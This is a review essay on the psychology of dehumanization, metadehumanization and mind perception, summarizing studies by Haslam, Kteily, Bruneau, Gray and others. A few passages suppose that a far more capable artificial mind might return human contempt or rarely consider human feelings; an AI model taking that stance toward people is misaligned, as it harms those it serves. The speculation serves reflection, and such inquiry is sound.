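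Enock and colleagues then ran seven experiments with 130 people each. The first three studied supporters and opponents of Brexit in Britain. In one, participants rated how typical twenty uniquely human traits were of each side. Half the traits were desirable and half undesirable, and earlier raters had judged the two halves equally human. If participants saw their opponents as more animal-like, they should have rated them lower overall. They rated the two sides similarly overall, but attributed more of the desirable traits to their own side and more of the undesirable ones to the other. The same thing happened with traits that distinguish humans from robots.

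The third experiment used the twenty traits that most distinguished humans from angels, nearly all of them faults. Participants rated their opponents an average of 44.3 out of 100 on these traits and their own side 18.4. They were clearly not humanizing their opponents, so attributing human traits to people does not always mean seeing them as more human.

The other four experiments added traits that humans share with animals or robots. Right-wing Brexit voters rated immigrants, and people who had never served a prison sentence rated convicted criminals. Desirability again explained most of the differences, but the gap between ratings of British people and immigrants also depended partly on whether a trait was uniquely human. The researchers found a similar effect when they combined the animal-related data on immigrants and criminals. They did not count it as animalistic dehumanization, because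 participants also rated the out-group lower on traits that humans share with animals. But the gap seems to be wider on the uniquely human traits, as Haslam's model would predict. The effect was small, but it makes the paper's claim of "no convincing evidence" a little too strong.

### The reply

In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) defended the theory against an earlier essay by Over, one of the researchers who ran these experiments. Their reply went online in November 2020, four months before the experiments were published, so they were responding to Over's general argument and not to the data.

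They stress that dehumanization is a matter of degree. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single human trait disproves dehumanization, but it doesn't explain the later results, because Enock and colleagues used a 100-point scale and enough participants to detect a moderate difference in degree.

Another objection in the reply is that words like "spiteful" mostly express moral disapproval. Such a word belongs in a test of dehumanization only if people consider it especially indicative of humanness, compared with other traits. Several of the disputed words meet this condition, since the thirty raters put "corrupt" and "arrogant" among the traits that most distinguish humans from animals. The objection is stronger against the comparison with angels, because almost any list of ways in which humans differ from angels will be a list of human faults and so will mainly measure disapproval.

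Vaes, Paladino and Haslam point out that how human a trait seems can depend on who has it. In earlier experiments, people judged the same trait more human when researchers told them it was typical of their own group. Vaes's later study of British people and immigrants, described in the previous section, took this into account. After controlling for how desirable the traits were, the difference between the two groups was 0.68 standard deviations for traits that distinguish humans from animals, but only 0.28 for traits that distinguish humans from robots. Vaes knew of no earlier study reporting mechanistic dehumanization of immigrants, so there is little evidence for it.

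Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, think Over attacked an exaggerated version of the theory but raised questions that the field needed to ask. Over, in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, maintains that hostility and stereotypes may explain what looks like dehumanization.

The criticism applies most strongly to studies that infer dehumanization from how many admirable human traits people attribute to a disliked group. It applies less to the finding that people rate themselves as more human than others, because that research took desirability into account. The criticism also doesn't settle whether humanness has exactly two senses. Enock and colleagues got three different lists of human traits by asking separately about animals, robots and angels, and they suspect that further comparisons, with rats, swans or medical robots, would produce more.

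Their own results also contain a puzzle. In all seven experiments, participants explicitly rated the out-group as less evolved than their own group on the drawing that runs from ape to upright human. In the Brexit experiment on robots, for example, they rated their own side 90.7 out of 100 on average and their opponents 70.0, even though they attributed human traits to both sides about equally overall.

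## Open dehumanization and how groups return it

In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) introduced the drawing of human evolution that Enock and colleagues later used. They designed it to measure blatant dehumanization, or openly rating a group as less evolved or less human. The drawing shows five silhouettes, from an ape-like ancestor on all fours, through one carrying a spear, to an upright modern human. Respondents read that some people "seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals." They then move a slider along the drawing to give each group a score from 0 to 100. Researchers usually subtract the other group's score from the score for the respondent's own group.

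Kteily and colleagues also showed the drawing to 96 Americans without the instructions, in case the instructions invited low ratings. These people placed Muslims 13.5 points below Americans, compared with 14.0 points when the instructions were included.

### Which groups people rate lower

In the first study, 172 Americans recruited online rated thirteen groups. They gave Americans an average of 91.5 and rated Europeans, Australians and Japanese people about the same. Chinese people averaged 3.1 points lower than Americans, South Koreans 4.7, Mexican immigrants 7.9, Arabs 10.6 and Muslims 14.0. Later samples rated groups that more often faced open hostility, including the Roma, Europe's largest ethnic minority, and members of the extremist group ISIS.

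| Raters | Group rated | Average gap | Median gap | Gap at the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 Americans | Arabs | 10.6 | 0 | 20 |
| 345 Americans, after the Boston Marathon bombing | Arabs | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
| 128 Britons, after two Muslim men murdered a soldier | Muslims | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| 906 Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |
| 300 Americans | ISIS members | 37.0 | 29 | 72 |

The median is the gap given by the person in the middle of the sample. At least half of the Americans in the first two rows rated Arabs no lower than Americans, so the average gap mostly reflects a minority who rated them much lower. In Hungary, most people rated the Roma lower than Hungarians, and the average rating of the Roma was only about 50.

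The gaps were larger among people who agreed that superior groups should dominate inferior ones (a correlation of 0.41 across the later studies). That belief correlated only weakly with infrahumanization (0.15). The two kinds of dehumanization were also only weakly related, so someone who thinks foreigners feel less compassion is not much more likely to call them less evolved. This is evidence against treating infrahumanization as a mild version of blatant dehumanization.

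Kteily and colleagues also report that blatant dehumanization rose after the Boston bombing of April 2013. Two months before the attack, Americans rated Arabs 10.8 points below themselves. The gap was 15.6 points about two weeks after it and 10.1 six months after. Infrahumanization did not change reliably. But the researchers surveyed different people before and after the attack, and most of the increase came from higher ratings of Americans. Only those who suspected Islamic terrorism tended to rate Arabs lower.

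### What the ratings predict beyond dislike

People who rate a group as less evolved usually dislike it too. In these studies, the two correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6. To separate them, Kteily and colleagues also asked people how warm or cold they felt toward each group. Among Hungarians who felt equally cold toward the Roma, those who placed the Roma lower on the drawing were more willing to cut Roma access to social housing and spent less of an imaginary budget on integrating them. They also felt less anger and compassion when they read a true news story about football hooligans who threatened Roma schoolchildren.

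The results for violence were less consistent. In one American study, people who rated Arabs lower were more likely to support torture and the bombing of civilians, but this link was no longer reliable after accounting for dislike. The link remained in the British study and in the study of ISIS. *A New Approach to Target Dehumanization*, from the peacebuilding organization Beyond Conflict, describes similar links elsewhere. Colombians who dehumanized members of the FARC guerrilla movement, for example, were more likely to oppose the peace deal with it and to support punishing its members' children.

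Adjusting for dislike with one warmth question doesn't fully remove its influence. Suppose hostility to the Roma is a single attitude that the warmth question and the drawing each measure imperfectly. Two Hungarians who give the same answer about warmth may still differ in hostility, and the drawing will pick up part of that difference. The drawing would then predict support for discrimination "beyond dislike" even if dehumanization were not a separate attitude. The British study is less open to this objection because it measured prejudice with six questions instead of one.

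Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018), in *Denying Humanity*, tested whether brain activity differs between judging how human a target is and judging how much one likes it. They scanned 24 adults who rated ten targets, including surgeons, Muslims, homeless people, puppies and rats. Participants placed each target on the evolution drawing and rated how much they liked it, how similar it was to themselves and how much its members varied. When they used the drawing, activity in parts of the left frontal and parietal cortex was higher for targets they placed lower. When they rated liking, activity in the posterior cingulate cortex was higher for targets they liked more. Neither pattern appeared when participants answered the other question.

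The left frontal region also responded more to animals than to people. It seemed to respond more to low-status groups, such as homeless people, than to high-status ones, but that difference was not quite statistically reliable. The sample was small, and Bruneau and colleagues had not predicted which regions would respond. Still, the scans suggest that people treat how evolved a group is and how likable it is as different questions, though they can't establish that people believe their own answers about how evolved a group is.

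### A belief or an insult

People may not take the drawing literally. On a scale from 0 to 20, participants in the scanner study rated toddlers at about 11, well below homeless people (15.8) and Muslims (16.7). Presumably none of them thought that toddlers belong to an earlier species, so they must have been using the drawing to express something else, such as maturity or ability. Puppies scored only 6.4, although participants liked them about as much as they liked Americans.

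Bruneau and colleagues agree that people probably use the drawing as a metaphor for superiority in morality, civilization or mental capacity. In the ISIS study, Americans who put ISIS members lower on the drawing also tended to call them immature, irrational and backward, but were hardly more likely to call them passive, a trait associated with machines. A low score can therefore combine judgments about someone's mind and morals, and the score alone doesn't show how much of each.

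Kteily and colleagues tried to show that the ratings have effects that only a belief about minds would explain. They reasoned that people who see others as animals will think education is wasted on them and prefer to control them. They asked the Americans in the ISIS study to divide money between more policing of Muslim communities in the United States and libraries and schools for those communities. Participants who rated ISIS members as less evolved gave more to policing, even after the researchers accounted for dislike. But fear of terrorism could produce the same choice, and the participants had rated ISIS members, not the people the libraries would have served.

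Some people may also move the slider down because they are willing to be rude. Anyone comfortable calling a group less evolved may also be comfortable telling a stranger that he supports torture, which would make the two answers correlate. Petsko, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Blatant dehumanization in the mind's eye*, studied Americans' mental images of Arabs. Dehumanizing images were as common among people who rated Arabs high as among those who rated them low. This suggests that the slider partly measures who is willing to say such things openly. However, someone can pick up an image from films and cartoons without believing it is accurate.

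In their 2026 review, Vaes and colleagues argue that a person can dehumanize others without literally perceiving them as animals or objects. That seems right, so a gap of 30 points is evidence that many Hungarians are willing to rank the Roma below themselves, but not that anyone thinks the Roma are a lower species. The reasons for the low ranking probably include low opinions of the Roma's abilities, moral disapproval and contempt.

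### Returning the contempt

In September 2015, police in Texas arrested Ahmed Mohamed, a fourteen-year-old who had brought a homemade clock to school, because adults there thought it looked like a bomb. "It made me feel like I wasn't human," he said afterwards. Kteily and Bruneau (2015), in *How Americans See Muslims*, used his case to explain how dehumanization might perpetuate itself. People who dehumanize a group find its members more threatening, so they may react to harmless things as if they were dangerous. The people they treat this way then conclude that others see them as animals.

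Metadehumanization is the belief that another group sees one's own group as less than human. In theory it can set off a loop between two groups, A and B:

1. Members of A come to believe that B sees them as less than human.
2. They begin to see B as less than human in return.
3. They become more willing to support aggression against B.
4. Members of B notice the aggression, conclude that A sees them as less than human, and go through the same steps.

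Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau (2016), in *They see us as less than human*, tested parts of this loop in ten studies with 3,440 people. The best evidence is for the step from feeling dehumanized to dehumanizing others, because the researchers tested it with experiments. Americans who learned that Arabs or Muslims dehumanized Americans became more likely to dehumanize that group. But when the researchers led Americans to dehumanize an out-group more, they did not become more convinced that it dehumanized them. This makes it less likely that people simply assume others share their own contempt.

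Such an experiment also presents Arabs or Muslims as hostile, which might by itself lower participants' opinion of them. Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau therefore distinguished feeling dehumanized from feeling disliked. Israelis who believed more strongly that Palestinians dehumanized them also dehumanized Palestinians more, which was linked to greater aggression, even after the researchers accounted for how disliked the Israelis felt. Landry and colleagues (2020) likewise found that feeling dehumanized leads to more hostility than feeling disliked.

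In their final experiment, Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau looked at why people respond this way. People seemed to do so partly because they felt their group's identity was under threat, and partly because they generally wanted to see the other group as it saw theirs. The second reason makes it harder to tell whether the drawing measures a belief or an insult. Someone who calls Arabs less evolved because he thinks they have called Americans animals may be returning an insult, without having changed his mind about what Arabs can think or feel.

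The evidence for the step from dehumanization to aggression is weaker, because it is correlational. Americans who felt dehumanized by Arabs were more likely to dehumanize Arabs, and those who dehumanized Arabs were more likely to support policies such as torture. Hungarians showed a similar pattern toward the Roma. The loop would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if people who already wanted harsh policies justified them by deciding that the other side was subhuman and despised their own group.

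*Darker Demons of Our Nature* says that blatant dehumanization promotes "vicious cycles of conflict". The studies by Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau support parts of such a cycle, but none follows two groups over time to test whether one side's aggression makes the other feel dehumanized and respond in kind.

### When the weaker side looks back

In these studies, the people returning the contempt mostly belonged to the stronger group. Kteily and Bruneau looked at the weaker side in *Backlash*, a 2017 paper about the 2016 Republican primaries. Americans who dehumanized Mexican immigrants and Muslims were more likely to support the harsh policies candidates proposed, and especially likely to support Donald Trump. Latinos and Muslims in the United States felt heavily dehumanized. The more they felt this, the more they favored violent over nonviolent collective action, and the less willing they were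 to help with counterterrorism. If those attitudes affected what people did, they could give the majority new reasons for hostility. This evidence is also correlational.

During the 2014 war in Gaza, in which Palestinians suffered far more of the casualties, Bruneau and Kteily surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians for *The enemy as animal* (2017). Each side dehumanized the other to an extreme and similar degree. In early figures that Kteily and colleagues published, Palestinians rated Israelis about 35 points below their own group. The link between dehumanization and hostility was about equally strong on both sides, even when the researchers controlled for political ideology.

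These results show that a group can look down on people who have power over it, but not that either side's contempt caused the other's. The war gave both sides reasons to hate each other that had little to do with what the enemy thought of them.

The two sides may also dehumanize each other in different ways, which a single slider from ape to human can't measure. *Apology and Its Acceptance* suggests that people harmed by a stronger group tend to see it as a machine that cannot feel, while the stronger group sees its victims as inferior to humans, which eases its guilt. In one study it describes, Palestinians were less likely to see Israelis as able to feel, and Palestinians who saw Israelis as more machine-like were more willing to punish them.

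### Beliefs that exaggerate the contempt

Groups return dehumanization based on how they believe the other side sees them, and they may be wrong. In 2020, Moore-Berg and colleagues compared how American Democrats and Republicans saw each other with how they thought the other party saw them. The two parties disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, but each thought the other's prejudice and dehumanization were roughly twice as strong as they were.

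*Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* notes that partisans also overestimate how willing the other party's members are to use violence. In one survey it cites, people guessed that 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2%. *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups* proposes that people dehumanize the other party more when they imagine that its members understand the world very differently from themselves. Accurate information about the other party's views makes people dehumanize it less.

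When people exaggerate how little the other side thinks of them, their belief could partly come true. Suppose each party rates the other 20 points below itself but believes that the other rates it 40 points below. If people respond to what they believe, both parties will start to rate each other lower, and the belief will become less exaggerated. But if they returned all the contempt they thought they received, the real gap would soon match the imagined one. The overestimate is still so large that people probably return only part of that contempt.

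Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, give another reason to be careful with surveys taken at one moment. They followed partisans during the 2020 presidential election and found that the factors that distinguish people who feel more hated from those who feel less hated can differ from the factors that change how hated one person feels. For instance, people who post a lot about politics might feel more hated than others, even if posting more would not make any of them feel more hated. Similarly, people who feel dehumanized may be more aggressive than others without becoming more aggressive when they feel more dehumanized.

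### What the loop needs

The loop of dehumanization can run between unequal groups only if the stronger side cares what the weaker side thinks of it, and the weaker side can form a view and make it known. A farmer doesn't feel insulted by what his cattle think of him, and he wouldn't treat them worse for it. Americans and Israelis reacted to the contempt of people with much less power, so strength alone doesn't protect a group from feeling insulted.

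Humans would meet the second condition with a far more capable mind, and many would probably tell it that it was only a machine. Whether the loop began would then depend on how much that mind cared about their opinion. If it had inherited the human wish for respect, it might take the remark as an insult and return it, even if its abilities far exceeded theirs. If it did not care, neither their contempt nor their goodwill would change how it regarded them. Goodwill did have an effect in one of Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau's studies, where Americans who learned that Muslims saw Americans as fully human came to see Muslims as more human in turn.

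## Two dimensions on which people judge minds

When people give someone a low score on the ape-to-human drawing, they may be judging that person's mind, morals or status. In their 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues asked only about minds, one mental capacity at a time.

Visitors to a website chose from 24 short surveys. Eighteen dealt with one mental capacity each, such as feeling pain, planning or remembering. The other six asked for personal judgments, such as which character the visitor liked more. Every survey used the same thirteen characters:

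- **Living humans:** a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent
- **Animals:** a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee
- **Others:** a dead woman, a "sociable" robot named Kismet, and God

Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of the capacity. Gray and colleagues analyzed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, most of them white and Christian.

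### How eighteen capacities became two dimensions

The averaged answers formed a table with a row for each character and a column for each capacity. Some columns were nearly identical. For example, the characters that respondents thought most capable of hunger were mostly the ones they thought most capable of fear. Factor analysis summarizes columns that rise and fall together using a few underlying scores. Here, two scores, experience and agency, accounted for 97% of the variation in the table.

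A capacity's "loading" is how closely it follows each score, where 1 is a perfect match. These are some of the loadings that Gray and colleagues published:

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Agency explains about as much of the variance as experience once the factors are rotated, although Gray and colleagues report 88% for experience and 8% for agency. Those percentages come from before rotation. Factor analysis first extracts the score that explains the most variance, which here was roughly the overall amount of mind, since a woman was rated above a frog on nearly every capacity. Rotation then turns the axes, without moving any of the characters, until each axis lines up with its own cluster of capacities. Squaring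 and adding the published loadings gives about 48% of the variance for each dimension after rotation.

| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | High | High |
| Baby | High | Low |
| Family dog | High | Low |
| Robot | Very low | Moderate |
| God | Low | High |

Respondents saw God as able to plan and judge but hardly able to feel hunger or fear, so a single scale from less mind to more mind would fit God poorly. Respondents with stronger religious beliefs rated God higher in agency and rated the woman, the girl, the dog and the chimpanzee lower. Part of that contrast may come from the method, because respondents compared characters in pairs, and rating God higher meant rating the other character lower.

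People see newer machines much as they saw the robot. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, 300 people judged pictures of 251 robots. They generally attributed more agency than experience to the robots, and more of both to those that looked more human.

### Sparing pain and saving a life

In the correlations given earlier, reluctance to harm a character was linked mainly to experience, and deserved punishment mainly to agency. People can therefore think a mind much less capable than their own without being more willing to hurt it. A very capable mind that judged humans in the same way could think we plan poorly and still be reluctant to cause us pain, provided it thought we could feel it.

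The survey also asked respondents which character they liked more, which they would rather make happy, which was more likely to have a soul, and which they would save from an event that would otherwise destroy all trace of both. Answers to each question correlated with both dimensions, at between 0.38 and 0.72. A character's low agency barely affected whether respondents minded hurting it, but they were less likely to save a character with low agency.

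Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, compared pain and death more directly. They had 161 students rate how well 22 humans and animals could think and how much they could feel, and say whether it would be worse to torture each one or to kill it painlessly. The students judged killing worse relative to torture the more they believed a victim could think, and torture worse the more they believed it could feel.

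Another 163 students each judged either killings or torturings. The victim's perceived ability to feel predicted how strongly they condemned each act, and its perceived ability to think added nothing to the prediction. The students rated ants as slightly better thinkers than pigeons (2.66 against 2.45 out of 5) but less able to feel (2.19 against 2.58), and they objected much less to harming ants. The two ratings correlated at 0.82 overall, however, so their effects are hard to separate.

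The students also condemned killing a human more strongly than their ratings of human minds could explain, but they showed little sign of this extra concern when judging torture. If the extra concern comes from favoring one's own species, humans could not expect it from a mind that did not regard them as its own kind.

None of these correlations shows that seeing less feeling in a creature makes people more willing to harm it. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010) ask whether people eat cows because they see little mind in them, or see little mind in cows because they eat them. They also connect mind perception to moral typecasting, the tendency to see someone as either a moral agent or a moral patient, but not both.

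### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that the 2007 survey shows how people compare different beings, but not which mental capacities they think belong together. Each respondent judged the characters on only one capacity. Similar rankings for joy and pain from two different groups don't show that anyone thinks joy and pain are closely related.

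They therefore reversed the task, so that each participant rated one character on forty capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot, chosen because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do. A later study used 21 characters, from a stapler to an adult human. Three clusters appeared every time:

- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, along with free will
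- **Heart:** embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and self-restraint
- **Mind:** seeing, hearing and remembering, along with making choices and working toward a goal

Each cluster contains some capacities from experience and some from agency, so describing the robot as "low experience, moderate agency" leaves out part of how participants judged it. They readily agreed that it could see and sense temperature, which are kinds of experience in a broad sense, but they denied it free will and a sense of right and wrong, which are kinds of agency.

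Before running these studies, Weisman and colleagues had repeated the original survey with 248 people and found two dimensions much like agency and experience, which accounted for 42% and 39% of the variance. Afterwards they tested whether their longer list of capacities had produced the third cluster. They put all forty capacities into the original format, with 549 people, and again found two dimensions, so the third cluster came from the change in format rather than the longer list.

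Suppose a hundred people judge a robot. Nearly all of them deny that it gets hungry, but they disagree about whether it could feel pride. Those who think it could will probably think it could also feel guilt, so ratings of pride and guilt vary together, separately from ratings of hunger. The 2007 analysis averaged over respondents, which removed this disagreement, and the robot scored low on both hunger and pride. The result was therefore determined by differences between characters.

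In *A question of perspective*, Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025) tested this explanation by analyzing differences between the characters separately from differences between the people judging them. In samples of 157 and 150 people, the differences between characters produced two dimensions resembling agency and experience, while the differences between judges produced three resembling body, heart and mind. This largely settles the dispute, because both structures can be correct, each for a different source of variation.

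"Agency" also covers a mixed group of capacities. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, points out that memory, morality and recognizing emotions are not obviously matters of acting on the world. When he added more capacities, agency split into two parts, one covering moral judgment, planning and self-control, and the other covering perceiving, learning and communicating. People could therefore credit someone with excellent perception and memory while thinking him incapable of moral judgment.

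Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue for a single dimension. In four studies, students rated at least forty entities, including a chair, a rock, Google and the United Nations, and one dimension explained 80 to 85% of the variance. This is closer to the 2007 result than it sounds, since the first score there explained 88% before rotation. Including chairs and rocks also increases the share of variance that comes from the difference between having a mind and having none. Each student rated no more than nine capacities. Even if one dimension explains most of the variation, the rest distinguishes a baby from a robot, and people treat those two very differently.

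The models also suggest different forms of dehumanization. Waytz and colleagues match experience to what Haslam calls human nature, and agency to what he calls human uniqueness. On this view, denying people experience likens them to machines, and denying them agency likens them to animals. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people liken someone to a machine by emphasizing the mind at the expense of body and heart, and to an animal by emphasizing the body. Their model also puts guilt and pride in a different cluster from fear, which resembles the distinction between secondary and primary emotions.

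### Evidence from other countries

Most of these participants were North American. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) reports a large web survey, run from Japan, that found two dimensions, "emotion" and "intelligence", which correspond to experience and agency. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara, 2019) reports the usual two dimensions among Americans and Canadians, but the answers of 291 Fijians had a third dimension, concerning social relationships.

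Weisman later led a survey of adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. People in all five countries separated bodily sensations from thinking, but they differed over social emotions, which some grouped with the body, some with the mind and some with neither. The distinction between body and mind therefore seems to be more widespread than the three-way division that treats social emotions as a separate category.

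In the most recent work, *How Does the Mind Grow?*, Meng, Oguni and colleagues (2026) asked adults in six countries, including Mexico, Japan and South Africa, when they think each capacity first appears in a child. In every country the answers fell along two dimensions. People thought seeing, fear, hunger and pain come early, and reasoning, beliefs, self-restraint and pride come later. Meng told the Association for Psychological Science that he had expected cultural differences, and that six countries are too few to call the pattern universal.

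### What makes people look for a mind

These surveys told people to think about minds, but in ordinary life people often don't bother to, even with other people. Waytz and colleagues describe the ability to think about minds as a tool that people use when it serves a purpose. They identify two purposes, and a feature of the other being that also matters.

One purpose of seeing minds in things is to predict and control them. A car normally seems mindless, but it may seem to have a mind of its own if it lurches forward when the driver brakes. In one experiment, people who were denied control over a set of moving marbles were more likely to think the marbles had intentions. People also see more intention behind bad outcomes than good ones, probably because they search harder for the causes of bad outcomes.

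The other purpose is company. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which lonely people attributed more mental states to pets and machines and believed more strongly in God. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the main studies and found insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism. Short-term loneliness might still have an effect.

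Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, ask whether these motives also direct attention to different parts of a mind. This is plausible, since a general trying to predict an enemy needs to know what he is planning and can ignore whether he is in pain, while a friend would want to know about the pain.

People also see more mind in those who are like them. In one study that Waytz and colleagues describe, people judged those who shared their politics to be rational and those who didn't to be less capable of logical analysis. People also see more mind in things that look human, and in things that move at about human speed, which is called timescale bias.

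All of these influences could be weak in a mind far more capable than ours. It might predict people from records of their behavior, find company among its own kind, and see little resemblance between itself and us. Such a mind could know that humans have feelings and still rarely think about those feelings.

### A higher threshold for out-group faces

Group membership can affect whether someone sees a mind in a face. In *Group membership alters the threshold for mind perception*, Hackel, Looser and Van Bavel (2014) blended photographs of human faces with faces of dolls and statues in varying proportions. They told participants that some faces came from models in the participants' own group and others from models in another group. Participants rated how much of a mind each face had, and the researchers calculated how human a face had to be before people reliably saw a mind in it.

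In the first experiment, the researchers had just assigned participants to groups that meant nothing outside the laboratory. The threshold was 63% human for a face from the participant's own group and 67% for a face from the other group. In the second, New York University students had a higher threshold for faces from Boston University, but only if they identified strongly with their own university.

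The difference of four percentage points is small, and a real person's face is far above either threshold, so the bias would not lead anyone to mistake a foreigner for a doll. But it is evidence that an outsider's face has to look slightly more human before people see a mind behind it, even when the groups have no history of conflict. The result also fits the electrode studies by Vaes and colleagues, in which group membership affected brain activity only after people had begun to distinguish humans from dolls.

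The third experiment, with Democrats and Republicans, complicates any link between seeing a mind and caring about it. Participants who found the other party threatening had a lower threshold for seeing minds in its members' faces. Hackel and colleagues compare these participants to soldiers on a battlefield, who have good reason to detect enemy minds, but leave open whether threatened people see more agency in their opponents or more experience. If they see only more agency, they may become better at anticipating their opponents without becoming more reluctant to hurt them.

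## Whether weaker minds are seen as needing protection

People see babies as having little agency but a large capacity for experience, and are very reluctant to hurt them. If weakness generally made a mind seem more sensitive, a being far more capable than humans might want to protect humans because they plan so badly. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) proposed a mechanism that could have this effect.

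Gray and Wegner note that a moral act usually involves two parties, such as a thief and the person he steals from. They suggest that moral typecasting happens because people carry these roles over from the act to the person. Once people think of a man as a thief or a rescuer, they find it harder to imagine him being hurt, and if they think of him as a victim, they find it harder to hold him responsible for anything.

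### How much pain heroes and villains feel

In one study, 60 people read about either Chris, an ordinary man in his twenties, or Matthew, an adult with the mental functioning of an eight-year-old. In both versions, the man did two good things, such as defusing a bomb, and two bad things, such as stealing a painting, always on someone else's orders. Participants held Matthew less responsible than Chris (4.25 against 5.54 out of 7), but agreed more strongly that Matthew could feel pain and pleasure (5.83 against 4.28).

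Chris's second score is oddly low. Taken literally, it means participants barely believed that a healthy young man can feel pain or pleasure. They were probably answering a different question, such as how easily he would get hurt, so the gap may reflect how fragile each man seemed.

Another study asked 38 people to imagine fourteen others stepping barefoot on broken glass. The fourteen included Mother Teresa, Martin Luther King, Hitler, the serial killer Ted Bundy, an orphan and a radiology technician. Participants chose a drawing of a face to show how much pain each person would feel, and rated how much praise or blame that person deserved. The more extreme the praise or blame, the less pain they expected the person to feel (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation was similar without the villains (−0.64) or without the heroes (−0.66).

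Famous heroes differ from orphans in other ways, however. King had endured jail and threats, so people had reason to think him tough. Gray and Wegner therefore also compared two fictional men, Michael and Jeffrey, who differed only in that Jeffrey led and Michael followed. In one story, Jeffrey walked out of a meeting to protest a plan to scrap their company's environmental policies, and Michael walked out after him. Later, scalding coffee spilled on both of them. Participants rated who felt more pain, from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 3.16, so they leaned toward Michael. When Jeffrey instead took the lead in polluting, the average was 3.64.

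These effects are modest, and Gray and Wegner report that some were harder to detect when participants did not compare two people directly. In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, a plan for repeating the work, Xiao calls the original studies underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to give reliable results. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication. That study found that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult, which most theories would predict. It did not test whether people think heroes feel less pain.

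In the last study, 82 people were asked to divide three pills between the members of various pairs. Half were told that the pills caused brief pain, and the rest that they caused pleasure. Participants gave Bundy the most pain, but they also gave the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa more pain and less pleasure than they gave a teacher or a technician. "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain," one participant said of the Dalai Lama. The instructions had reminded participants that some people are more sensitive than others, so the study doesn't show that they would have thought of this unprompted.

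General ability did not have the same effect as moral responsibility. When Jeffrey persuaded Michael to leave a restaurant without paying, participants thought Jeffrey would feel less pain from a fall. When he persuaded Michael to book certain flights, they didn't think he would feel less pain, although they thought he had acted just as deliberately. In another study, participants rated a chief executive as far more powerful than a psychopath who worked in a nursing home, yet they thought a murderer was more likely to kill the executive than the psychopath.

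This is a problem for the hopeful idea. On this theory, a very capable mind that thought humans slow would have no reason to think them more sensitive unless it also considered them less responsible for what they do, as people consider children.

### Whether every wrong needs a victim

In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) extended typecasting into a general theory of moral judgment. They argue that people recognize wrongdoing by matching it to a template in which an agent intentionally makes a patient suffer. When people see only an agent or only a patient, they infer the other. After an unexplained disaster, for example, they may blame a witch or a god.

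The main criticism is that people condemn many acts that hurt nobody. Many people, for example, still object to sex between adult siblings after learning that the siblings used protection and enjoyed it. Other psychologists argue that morality also covers loyalty, respect for authority and purity.

Gray, Young and Waytz reply that an act only has to seem harmful. They compare the objectors to someone who feels terrified on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon despite knowing it is safe. They also cite a study in which people, including political conservatives, identified victims even for breaches of loyalty, authority and purity. In another study, people read about someone burning a flag and then rated how painful it would be to stub a toe or cut a finger. Those who thought flag burning more immoral expected the injuries to hurt more, but did not find vinegar or sardines any more disgusting.

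These results are good evidence that people associate wrongness with suffering. But people may decide that flag burning is wrong first and think of a victim afterwards. The comparison with the walkway also makes the theory hard to refute, because even someone who denies that an act is harmful can count as sensing harm. The weaker claim that hurting someone is the most typical kind of wrong has better support. When researchers asked roughly 100 people to name an immoral act, 51% named killing, rape or some other deliberate harm.

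### Harm to robots, corpses and people

If people infer victims from wrongs, they might attribute a mind to something just because someone mistreats it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner tested this in four experiments with vegetative patients, robots and corpses (*The Harm-Made Mind*, 2013). In two of the stories they used, described in PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013), a nurse deliberately unplugged a vegetative patient's food supply and a scientist stabbed a robot named George with a scalpel. Participants attributed more mind to the victims when someone harmed them than when nobody did, including more capacity for self-control and planning. Typecasting doesn't predict this increase in perceived agency, since it holds that seeing someone as a moral patient makes them seem less of an agent.

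A fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants who read that a boss physically abused an employee named Sharon thought she had less mind, and less ability to feel pain, than did participants who read that he treated her normally. Ward, Olsen and Wegner conclude that harm leads people to see more mind in victims who seem to have little, and less in those who clearly have one. They relate the second effect to dehumanization, which can make harm easier to justify.

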